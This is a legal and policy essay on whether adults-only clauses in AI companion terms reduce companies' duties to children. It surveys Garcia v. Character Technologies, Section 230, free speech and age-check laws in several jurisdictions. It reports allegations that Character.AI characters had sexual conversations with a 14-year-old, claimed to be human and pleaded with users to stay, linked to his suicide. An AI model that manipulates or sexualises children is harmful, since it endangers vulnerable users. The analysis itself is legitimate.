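Two differences make the chatbot company's position weaker than Tokai's. Tokai's lighters always reached children through a mother or grandmother, and Hecht accepted that parents are far better placed than manufacturers to keep lighters away from children. A child can get a companion app without an adult, because the company opens the account itself. A lighter also works the same way for everyone, so a lock that stops a toddler may annoy an adult with arthritis. A chatbot can treat a suspected twelve-year-old differently without affecting adults,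 if the company can tell them apart.

### Age labels on toys and magnets

A company that sells to children can't limit its duties just by printing an age range on the box. In *Metzgar v. Playskool Inc* (1994), a 15-month-old boy choked to death on a block from a set labelled for ages one and a half to five. The trial judge ruled against his parents, partly because he thought the danger was too obvious to need a warning. The Third Circuit revived the case. According to LexPlug's *Metzgar v. Playskool, Inc*, a summary for law students, the court held that the label didn't automatically stop a slightly younger child from being an intended user. A twelve-year-old on an app for ages 13 and over could make a similar argument.

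Congress dealt with age labels more directly in 2008. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a children's product is one designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger, and its maker has to meet strict limits on lead and pay an outside laboratory to test it. To decide whether something is a children's product, regulators consider four things:

- what the manufacturer says about the intended use, including on a label, "if such statement is reasonable"
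- whether the packaging, display or advertising presents it as suitable for children that young
- whether consumers commonly recognise it as meant for them
- guidelines on which ages suit which toys, written by the staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency in charge.

A company can't escape the rules by labeling a teddy bear "for adults." Its statement does count when it is plausible, though, and the word "primarily" excludes many products that children use, such as ordinary ballpoint pens. ChatGPT wouldn't qualify either, however many twelve-year-olds use it. The Act also covers physical articles, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that isn't part of a toy. A court could still borrow the condition that a company's statement about its intended users counts only when it is plausible. An app full of cartoon animals would then need better evidence that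 it is for adults than a sentence in its terms.

The CPSC's long fight over small magnets shows how hard it can be to protect children from a product genuinely meant for adults. Buckyballs and Zen Magnets were sets of tiny, powerful magnetic balls that office workers arranged into shapes. A child who swallows two of them can be severely injured because the magnets attract each other through the walls of the gut. Younger children put them in their mouths, and some teenagers used them to imitate tongue piercings.

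The maker of Buckyballs labelled them for ages 13 and up, then changed the label in 2010 to say they should be kept away from all children. The CPSC decided that warnings weren't working and began proceedings in 2012 to force a recall. The balls get separated from the box and its label, so a parent who finds one on the carpet may not know what it is.

Zen Magnets, a small Colorado company, challenged the CPSC with some success. In 2016 an administrative judge found that its magnets were not defective when sold with proper warnings and age recommendations, but the agency's commissioners overruled him the following year. Also in 2016, a federal appeals court struck down the CPSC's general rule against such magnets because the agency hadn't properly justified its estimates of the injuries and of the magnets' value to the public.

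The CPSC later estimated that American emergency rooms treated about 2,400 people a year for swallowing magnets between 2017 and 2021. Under a new rule it issued in 2022, loose magnets small enough to swallow must be weak if they come in a product for amusement or stress relief, even if the product is only for adults.

The administrative judge's decision is one of the best precedents for people who think exclusions should count, because an honest, prominent warning persuaded him that an adult product was acceptable, though a clause in an app's terms is much less prominent than a warning on a box. The later rule is a better precedent for their opponents, because the CPSC took a harmless pleasure away from adults when too many children were ending up in hospital, a trade-off that Hecht wanted courts to make carefully.

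### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. According to her complaint, he talked to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, some of which had romantic and sexual conversations with him. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball, and he wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the character.

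Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She objected to both the content of the conversations and the way the company had built the app. The app didn't confirm users' ages or let them filter out indecent content, and it gave characters human habits such as stammering and appearing to type. Many characters insisted they were real people.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that everything in the complaint was true and decide only whether it amounted to a valid claim.

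Conway held that Character.AI was a product for product liability claims about defects in the app, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it, such as what a character said. She thought the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

On negligence, Judge Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app gave it a special duty to Sewell. Florida courts normally impose a duty to prevent suicide on those who have custody of the person, such as a hospital with a patient. But Florida also has a general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Conway found this rule sufficient because releasing the app created the risk and Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew about it.

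Claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment also survived. A claim that the company had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16 survived too. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component and had knowingly helped the company. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the founders could be sued in Florida.

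Conway left open whether Character.AI was defective and whether it caused Sewell's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she couldn't consider evidence of anything Google had done to correct the problems its employees had raised in 2021.

Conway also didn't have to decide what a company owes an excluded user. Until August 2024, app stores rated Character.AI as suitable from age 12, so Sewell was old enough to use the app under its makers' own description. A company that had barred fourteen-year-olds could argue that *Garcia* doesn't apply to it. That argument probably wouldn't succeed in Florida, because the duty Conway recognised depends on whether the company created a foreseeable risk, not on whom it invited to use the product.

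The defendants asked to appeal the ruling immediately, but Conway refused in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and no appeal court ever considered it. On 7 January 2026 the parties told her they had agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases, with families in New York, Colorado and Texas. Conway dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask her to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court papers didn't disclose the terms.

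### Whether a chatbot is a product

Lawyers have treated *Garcia* as a turning point. The practitioner guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to AI. But *Garcia* is a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, so it is limited evidence of what courts are doing.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, let alone a defective one. It has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting partly on this ground, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Judge Schulman in San Francisco also faces the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, in the group of cases that includes *Raine v. OpenAI*.

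People who say software is unlike a toy can cite some respectable old cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. It seems odd to let users sue over a chatbot's dangerous mistake when readers can't sue over a book's.

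The comparison Conway used against this is weak. She relied on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit somebody, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him. An app can distract a driver whatever the words on the screen mean, but Sewell was allegedly harmed by the meaning of the conversations. If a conversation counts as a design defect because the design made it possible, people could recast almost any complaint about words as one about design.

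Still, some features of a companion app are easy to separate from the ideas it expresses. A company could check ages, limit hours of use or stop its characters from pleading with users to stay, all without restricting which subjects users can discuss. These features also matter most to excluded users. A companion app also differs from the mushroom book, which gave every reader the same text and had no way to learn what happened to them after they used it.

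The critics' more practical objection is that a toy is finished when it leaves the factory, whereas a chatbot gives different answers to the same question and its maker keeps changing it. A family that blames the design usually has to show a reasonable alternative, and it may be hard to prove that another version would have answered better without being worse at something else. This is a bigger problem for claims about a single bad reply than for claims about a missing age check. A company that can quickly update its chatbot also has less excuse for leaving a known danger in place than a toymaker that has already sold its toys.

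The European Union has settled the question by legislation, but it remains uncertain for British and American families. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm, and a company can't exclude its liability by contract.

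Even in the United States, a family can win without proving that an app is a product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Instagram bars children under 13, so the jury held Meta responsible to someone its terms had excluded for years. It awarded her $6 million in total against the two companies, and both said they would appeal. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million under a consumer protection law.

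These verdicts don't bind other judges, but they show that jurors will blame a company for the design of something people use voluntarily, and that a minimum age in the terms doesn't necessarily prevent this. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 isn't strictly a precedent. But Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it encouraged the states to pursue more cases, and many of the accusations in their October suits against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta had just settled.

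### Section 230 and Doe v. Grindr

An online company sued in an American court will usually invoke Section 230 before it argues about product liability. Under this 1996 law, Facebook doesn't count as the publisher of its users' posts, so someone defamed in a post can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook.

*Doe v. Grindr* is the hardest case for the view that the law already protects foreseeable users. Grindr is a dating app for gay and bisexual adults, and its terms bar anyone under 18. In 2019 a fifteen-year-old boy in a small Canadian town signed up by claiming to be an adult. Over four days the app matched him with four men, each of whom sexually assaulted him. He sued Grindr in California for defective design, negligence and failure to warn, among other claims.

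The plaintiff was an excluded user whom Grindr could easily have foreseen, and his injuries were terrible. But in February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred these claims. It reasoned that the duty he wanted would have required Grindr to stop adults and children from communicating with each other, which is a publisher's job. The court therefore did not have to consider whether Grindr had been careless, or whether his lie about his age should count against him.

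A magistrate judge in Florida had taken nearly the opposite view of the same app six months earlier. In *T.V. v. Grindr*, also about a minor, she treated the lack of age detection tools and the display of the nearest users first as Grindr's own design choices. Conway quoted this approvingly in *Garcia*, but noted that Grindr had objected to the magistrate judge's recommendation and that the parties ended the case before any district judge adopted it, so it has little authority.

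The Florida view seems better on age checks. A nightclub can ask for identification at the door without listening to conversations inside. The Ninth Circuit had allowed a design claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged three young men to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. But their parents could blame the filter without mentioning anybody's messages, while the boy in *Doe* could not explain how he was hurt without mentioning the men Grindr introduced him to.

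A child hurt by a chatbot doesn't have that problem, or not to the same extent, because no other person wrote the replies. Section 230 defines a provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it, and a company whose model generates each sentence seems to fit. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said it wasn't meant to cover AI output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same thing during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

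A company could answer that its model learned from other people's writing and that it responds to users' prompts. Character Technologies could add that users invent many of its characters. That point has some force if a user writes an abusive character and publishes it for others. But in *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that even user-created characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

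Character Technologies didn't raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, so the case doesn't establish the claim in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots. The omission suggests that the company's lawyers didn't expect the argument to work, but other companies may still try it.

If a thirteen-year-old lies about her age to join an adults-only app and a man she meets there harms her, Section 230 may defeat her claim on the West Coast. It probably won't if the app's own AI character harms her. This difference is rather strange, since her lie and the company's failure to check it are the same in both cases.

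### Free speech

The First Amendment is a more serious defence for AI companies, because it doesn't depend on someone else having written the words. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' speech, and that a court couldn't hold the company liable for it.

Conway accepted half of this. She ruled that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller was allowed to defend young men's right to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that point in the case that the characters' output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, and she wanted it to explain what made them similar. Because speech expresses something, she borrowed Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question of whether a human is still making an expressive choice when a company hands the decision to a language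 model.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis in the ruling "cursory". The criticism is fair. A user who asks a chatbot to explain the case against a war receives an argument in English, and has the same interest in hearing it whether or not a human chose the words. It would be alarming if the government could ban the answer because no human did.

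Excluding children doesn't solve the problem, since children also have free-speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to minors. Although some of the games were extremely gory, the state couldn't show that they harmed children enough to justify the ban.

But even if a chatbot's replies are speech, a lawsuit about a chatbot isn't necessarily an attack on speech. A jury punishes a company for content if it blames the company for discussing a frightening subject with a fifteen-year-old. It is much less clearly doing so if it blames the company for ignoring its own ban on users that age, because the company had already decided not to speak to them. An adults-only clause may therefore weaken the company's free-speech defence.

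Warnings and age checks can still burden adults, who may not want to show identification before talking about something as private as their marriage. Some of Garcia's complaints, such as the one about characters who say they are real, are hard to describe without referring to what the characters said. If a court eventually gives chatbot output full protection, families will have to build their cases around access, time limits and warnings rather than the worst conversations.

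### Obvious risks and the AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue their developers for defective design or failure to warn. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, but developers could still raise First Amendment defenses, because Congress can't override the Constitution by statute.

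Product liability law often excuses a company from warning about an obvious danger, such as the sharpness of a knife. Hecht treated the mother's knowledge that lighters are dangerous as a point in Tokai's favour, though not a conclusive one. The AI LEAD Act would also require courts to presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18.

That would have mattered to the family in the Texas tower case, who lost because a fourteen-year-old knew electricity was dangerous in general. It would matter even more with chatbots. A company might argue that everyone knows a character isn't a real friend, but Garcia's complaint alleges that Sewell, like many children his age, was too immature to understand this. With the presumption, Garcia wouldn't have to begin by proving it.

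The bill's presumption is generous to a seventeen-year-old who has read about these lawsuits and lies about her age to use an adult app, since she may understand the risk better than her parents do. A flat rule for everyone under 18 is simpler than asking what each teenager understood, but a jury could reasonably think she bears some of the responsibility. The presumption does not help a 30-year-old man having a psychotic episode, who may be unable to see a danger that would be obvious to her.

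## The view that statutes and regulators should decide what a written exclusion is worth

While American judges disagreed about whether a lighter company had to plan for three-year-olds, the Consumer Product Safety Commission settled the matter with a rule. Since 1994, disposable lighters sold in the United States have had to pass a test in which at least 85 per cent of young children fail to operate them. The rule applied regardless of whom BIC or Tokai meant to sell to or what they printed on the packet. The agency's researchers later estimated that it had cut fires started by under-fives by 58 per cent.

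Some people want legislators and regulators to deal with chatbots in the same way. A company could then look up how much legal weight its age limit carries before it launches an app, instead of finding out from a jury after a child is hurt. Several governments have tried to write such rules, and they differ widely in how much weight they give a written exclusion.

### The case for rules set in advance

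Sewell Setzer's mother settled her lawsuit against Character Technologies almost two years after he died, so no court decided what the company had owed him or what it would have owed a child its terms excluded.

A legislature can answer in one sentence what a written exclusion is worth. It can provide that a girl who lies about her age still counts as a child, or that a company must check her age before relying on what she typed. It can also address harms that tort law mostly ignores, such as an AI companion that keeps a lonely teenager awake until three every night. Legislators can weigh adults' privacy against children's safety for everybody, while a jury in an injury case hears very little from the adults who enjoy the product.

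Rules set in advance can work alongside lawsuits. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can be enough to establish that a company was careless. Obeying the statute is good evidence of care but usually not a complete defence. For example, a homeowner who builds the pool fence his town requires can still lose a lawsuit if he leaves the gate open all summer.

The hard part for a legislature is choosing the trigger, the condition that makes a law's duties apply to a company. A written exclusion can greatly limit those duties under a narrow trigger, but may not limit them at all under a broad one.

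### Actual knowledge and "directed to children"

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires American companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to companies whose services are "directed to children" and to any other company with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information.

A company can't avoid the first trigger by declaring that its service is for adults. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, looks at the subject matter, the advertising, any animated characters and evidence about who uses the service. When it revised its rule in 2025, it added user reviews and the ages of people on similar services to the list.

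The second trigger is much more favorable to companies. A company whose service has a general audience has no duty to investigate users' ages. If it asks for a birth date and a ten-year-old answers truthfully, it knows she is ten. If she lies, it can normally believe her, and if it doesn't ask, it may never learn her age.

Congress had a decent reason for this rule in 1998. There was no cheap way to check ages online, and making every website collect proof of age would have undermined a law meant to protect privacy. But the rule lets a company say one thing to regulators and another to its customers. YouTube's terms barred children under 13, and according to the FTC it told an advertising company that it had no users that young, while presenting itself to toymakers as a leading way to reach young children. Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle the case in 2019. The FTC had based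 its case on channels that were obviously made for children. It would have been much harder to prove what YouTube knew about a particular nine-year-old watching other videos.

### British and European access tests

Britain's data protection regulator took the opposite approach in its children's code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. The code covers online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. The regulator has confirmed that this can include adults-only services. The company behind such a service has to either design its use of personal data with children in mind or keep children out effectively.

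The regulator was already sceptical of age limits that existed only in a product's terms. In April 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million over conduct that mostly predated the code. It had estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 used the app in 2020, although TikTok's own rules barred them. TikTok appealed.

Of these laws, the Online Safety Act 2023 tests a written exclusion most directly. A company may conclude that children can't use its service only if it verifies or estimates users' ages, with the result that "children are not normally able to access the service". Under the Act, a self-declared age counts as neither verification nor estimation. Ofcom, the regulator, also lists a ban on children in the terms among the methods it considers inadequate.

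A company that fails this test isn't automatically subject to the Act's child safety duties. They apply only if a significant number of children use the service, or if it is the kind of service likely to attract them. A forum for retired tax inspectors therefore doesn't have to keep children out. Evidence of who uses the service counts for more than the company's statement of whom it was meant for.

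Parliament wrote the Act for social media and search engines. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share characters with each other. A companion chatbot that only talks privately to one person can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap for illegal content.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms "accessible to minors" to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on what that means, which it uses to judge whether platforms comply. In the Commission's view, a platform that does nothing effective to keep minors out can't argue that they have no access just because its terms exclude them. If a platform sets its minimum age at 18 because of risks to minors, the Commission expects it to verify ages properly rather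 than accept a typed birth date.

An adults-only clause therefore gives the company another duty. A company could delete the clause to avoid that duty, but it would then be openly admitting minors and would have to protect them anyway. A larger gap is that the duty exempts small companies and covers only platforms that publish users' material. Character.AI looks like such a platform because it has a public library of characters, but a two-person startup offering a private companion does not.

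### Replika in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used general data protection law to penalise Luka, a San Francisco company whose companion app, Replika, excluded children only in its written terms. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, after finding that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block users who said they were children.

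The regulator issued its final decision on 10 April 2025 and fined Luka €5 million. EDPB's *AI*, a summary published by the board of European data protection regulators, reports that until the 2023 order Luka had no age checks at sign-up or during use, "despite having declared that minors were excluded". Luka also had not identified a legal basis for processing the data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. It had since introduced an age check, but the regulator found several faults in it.

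The fine was for all these failings together, so nobody can say how much of it was for the missing age checks. Still, the regulator's reasoning is a serious problem for the view that a written exclusion should reduce a company's duties, because Luka had said that children shouldn't use its product and the regulator expected it to act accordingly.

Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the case is pending, according to a note on the regulator's press release, Garante's *AI*. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the regulator's order against OpenAI in a similar case. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an Italian law firm's note, the court decided only that the regulator lacked jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. That ruling helps Luka only if it can make the same jurisdictional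 argument.

### Australia's rules for companion chatbots

In Australia, a company's duties depend on what its chatbot can produce. The industry drafted codes that eSafety registered in September 2025, and those covering companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. A company has to assess the risk that its chatbot will have sexual conversations with children or produce material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages before they can reach that material, and asking users their age is not enough. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

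Basing duties on what a product can produce avoids most arguments about who its intended users are. Under these codes, a companion that can produce explicit or dangerous material has to check ages even if its terms say "adults only". One that can't has few duties, even if half its users are 14. The approach works less well for attachment, because a fox character that begs a child to stay for another hour may never say anything a code would restrict.

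### California reverses its knowledge standard

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the legislature's own analysis, lists the law's requirements for when a company has a user it "knows is a minor". The company must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

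Other duties under SB 243 apply whatever the user's age. A company must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature also made companies tell every user that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which in effect requires them to publish a vague written exclusion.

In 2025 the legislature also considered AB 1064, a bill with a stricter trigger. It would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and promised to develop another bill. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child safety groups objected to the measure and the process.

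On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed the replacement, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. He said of the engineering behind these products, "Parents can't compete" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI, which Adam's parents are still suing, supported the law.

Adam's Law deletes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company must now either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, these protections include no lasting memory of past conversations, no push notifications and a two-hour daily limit. The company may lift those defaults for a user whose age it has not determined only if it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child.

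California's new law keeps the old phrase but reverses its effect. Under SB 243, a company could avoid duties by not learning users' ages, but a company that did so under the new law would have to sell adults a companion that doesn't remember them.

The age check is fairly modest and relies mainly on California's Digital Age Assurance Act. Under the act, parents enter a child's age when they set up a phone or computer, and the device passes an age bracket to each app. Nobody has to show photo identification, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that a developer who receives the signal is deemed to know the user's age range even if it "willfully disregards" the signal. The check might still treat a child using her mother's old tablet as an adult.

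A written exclusion keeps some value under Adam's Law if the company enforces it. A company that determines users' ages and bars children doesn't have to carry out the child risk assessments, pay for the independent audits or build the parental controls, but it does have to publish a description of how it checks ages.

But the law, oddly, gives fewer remedies to a child who gets past the check. A child harmed on an app that admits children can sue under the statute for several kinds of violation, but a child harmed on an adults-only app apparently can't, because the duties behind those claims apply only to companies that allow children. Prosecutors could still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one. The child would have to sue for ordinary negligence or product liability, claims the statute expressly leaves available.

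Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the old ones seem to end on 1 January that year, when new California laws normally take effect. That would leave six months without the break reminders or the rule on sexual material.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not provide to minors, including claims to be human or to have feelings, statements implying a personal relationship, flattery, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. The law applies to almost any general chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer service bots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

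This New York law also protects a minor only when the company has "actual knowledge" of the user's age. But its more important condition applies to every user. Before the company offers anyone an unsafe feature, it must use an approved or reasonable method to determine that the user isn't a known minor. It may take a user's word for being under 18 but not for being an adult, so adults will have to pass an age check before a chatbot may offer them unsafe features such as flattery.

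The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that these two standards conflict. I do not think they do.

The first condition protects a company that checked ages properly but was fooled by a fifteen-year-old, and the second removes the incentive not to check. It remains unclear whether a company gains "actual knowledge" when a user who passed the check mentions being in ninth grade.

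The council's stronger complaint was that students from poorer homes, who may use a chatbot in place of a private tutor, would lose useful tools. One of the twelve features is using personal information the chatbot learned more than twelve hours earlier. If a girl mentioned her dyslexia on Monday, a general assistant that remembered it on Tuesday would seem to break the law.

New York's law also voids any contract term that tries to waive a company's liability under the law or shift it to the user. That would stop a company from using its terms against the state's claims, but it wouldn't affect a waiver of an ordinary negligence claim. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a family can't sue under it. Penalties are up to $25,000 per violation, and Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court could also shut a chatbot down.

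### The GUARD Act and Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make the age limits that AI companion companies now set voluntarily a legal requirement. Companies would have to verify users' ages and keep everyone under 18 from using AI companions. Under the committee version published by Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, they could use a government identity document or another commercially reasonable method that can "reliably and accurately" tell whether a user is an adult, so a typed birth date would presumably not be enough.

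This bill would make it illegal to serve a fourteen-year-old, so nobody would argue about whether she was a foreseeable user. The drawback is that parents could not allow an exception, even for a seventeen-year-old who uses a companion to practise conversation.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed a different package of child safety measures in June, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that disagreements with the Senate left the package's future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

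### Age ratings as promises to parents

State attorneys general have acted without waiting for new statutes. Most states have a general law against deceiving consumers, and under such a law a written exclusion becomes evidence against the company that wrote it. If a company tells parents that its app is for ages 13 and up, a state can argue that this was a false reassurance.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices and public nuisance, and named Sam Altman as a defendant. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI aimed safety messages at families while tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 were using ChatGPT. The eight states that sued in October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out. These states challenge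 the age labels and also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to check whether users were children.

Kentucky had already made a similar argument in January against Character Technologies, arguing that the age ratings on Character.AI were misleading assurances. The company's bankruptcy generally wouldn't prevent a state from continuing a consumer protection suit, but Kentucky would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy court.

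These suits avoid some of the hardest questions in the families' cases. A state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death, only that OpenAI misled people about something that mattered to them. OpenAI can answer that an age label describes the app's content and doesn't guarantee who uses it. It could also say that Apple had no 13+ category until 2025, so 12+ was the nearest available. That explains why the label didn't say 13+, but not why OpenAI didn't choose the stricter 17+ rating if it thought younger children were at risk.

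Deception law is limited, though, because a company can be careless without being deceptive. If a company wrote "we bar children but don't check" in large letters, a state would struggle to call it deceptive.

### The same app under each trigger

Burrow, the invented companion app with the cartoon fox, bars everyone under 18 but relies on users to report their own age. If a medium-sized company ran it and all its chats were private, the company's duties would vary greatly from one law to another.

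| Law | Trigger | Does it apply to Burrow? | What the owner would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | "Directed to children", or actual knowledge of a child under 13 | Perhaps, because of the cartoon animals | Get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data |
| UK children's code | "Likely to be accessed by children" | Almost certainly | Handle data in a way that suits children, or keep them out effectively |
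| UK Online Safety Act | Children can get in, and many do or probably would | Probably not, unless users share characters or it searches the web | If it applies, check ages or protect children from harmful content |
| EU guidelines | Platform "accessible to minors" | Probably not while chats stay private | If they apply, verify that users are adults |
| EU data protection law, as applied to Replika | Processing personal data | Yes | Run working age checks, at sign-up and afterwards |
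| Australian codes | High risk of explicit or dangerous material | Yes, if the fox can produce it | Check ages before users can reach it |
| California's SB 243 | Company "knows" the user is a minor | Only for minors it has identified | Give those users reminders and block sexual material |
| California's Adam's Law | Offering a companion chatbot | Yes | Determine ages, or give everyone a child's version |
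| New York's law | Offering an unsafe feature | Yes | Check each user before the fox shows affection or uses its memory |
| GUARD Act (a bill) | Offering an AI companion | Yes | Verify every user and refuse minors |
| State deception law | Misleading statements to consumers | If it presents its age limit as a safeguard | Make the claim true, or stop making it |

SB 243 is the only chatbot law in the table under which Burrow's owner could benefit from knowing less about its users' ages, and the law's duties toward known minors are about to end.

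### The reward for not looking

A knowledge standard treats two otherwise identical companies differently if only one of them checks whether its users are children. Suppose Burrow's owner scans chats for signs of age and finds 500 children, while a rival deletes such data unread. Under a strict knowledge rule, the owner now has duties to each of those 500 children and the rival has none, even though the rival's users are no safer.

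Legislators have tried several alternatives to the plain knowledge standard. Colorado's privacy law covers a company that "willfully disregards" a user's age, which includes one that ignores strong hints but may not include one that arranged never to receive any. California's device signal gives the company age information whether or not it wants it. New York requires the company to check users' ages first. All three seem better than the plain knowledge standard, but the last two require adults to give up some information about themselves, which may matter more to people who confide in an AI companion than to most.

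The knowledge standard is fair to a small company with no reason to suspect that children use its product, and it doesn't force companies to collect data on all their users. Those advantages were worth more in 1998, when a website received little more than a child's email address, than they are now, when an AI companion company may receive months of a child's private conversation.

### How far an access test can reach

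A law can also err in the other direction and cover nearly everything. Children are likely to visit weather sites, encyclopedias and newspapers, so a trigger based on likely access covers services that few people consider risky. In 2025 some small British web forums, including one for hamster owners, closed because of the Online Safety Act, although its rules on illegal content contributed at least as much as its child-safety rules.

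The British code softens this by matching a company's duties to the risk. A weather site that collects almost no data has little to change. This is probably sensible, but it brings back the uncertainty that statutes were meant to remove. Burrow's owner would know that the code applied but would still have to guess what was proportionate.

American legislators also face free-speech challenges. California copied the British phrase into a 2022 law on children's data, and a federal judge blocked that law on those grounds in 2023 and again in 2025. The litigation has continued. The US Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites in 2025, but for AI products that aren't pornographic, New York may have to persuade a court that flattery and memory also justify a check.

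*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report by Ambrose (2026) for a think tank whose funders include technology companies, argues against age verification and blanket bans. It favors transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. State rules already differ. From next year, a company will be allowed to give a sixteen-year-old in California a chatbot with memory if it adds safeguards, while in New York the same feature would often be illegal.

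Companies also help write these rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have pressed states for wording that would exempt some of their key products. A narrow definition of "companion" can protect a company more than any clause in its terms, and few parents will read it. Juries are unpredictable, but companies can't lobby them, which is a good reason to keep negligence claims available alongside the statutes, as California has done.

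Most of these laws also protect only minors. New York's ban on flattery doesn't cover a man who has proved he is an adult, even if he uses a chatbot as his therapist against its terms. California's suicide protocol is an exception. SB 243 requires it for every user and Adam's Law keeps that requirement, so a company owes it to adults even if its terms forbid the conversation. The duty begins with what the user tells the chatbot, and nobody has to prove how old the company thought the user was.

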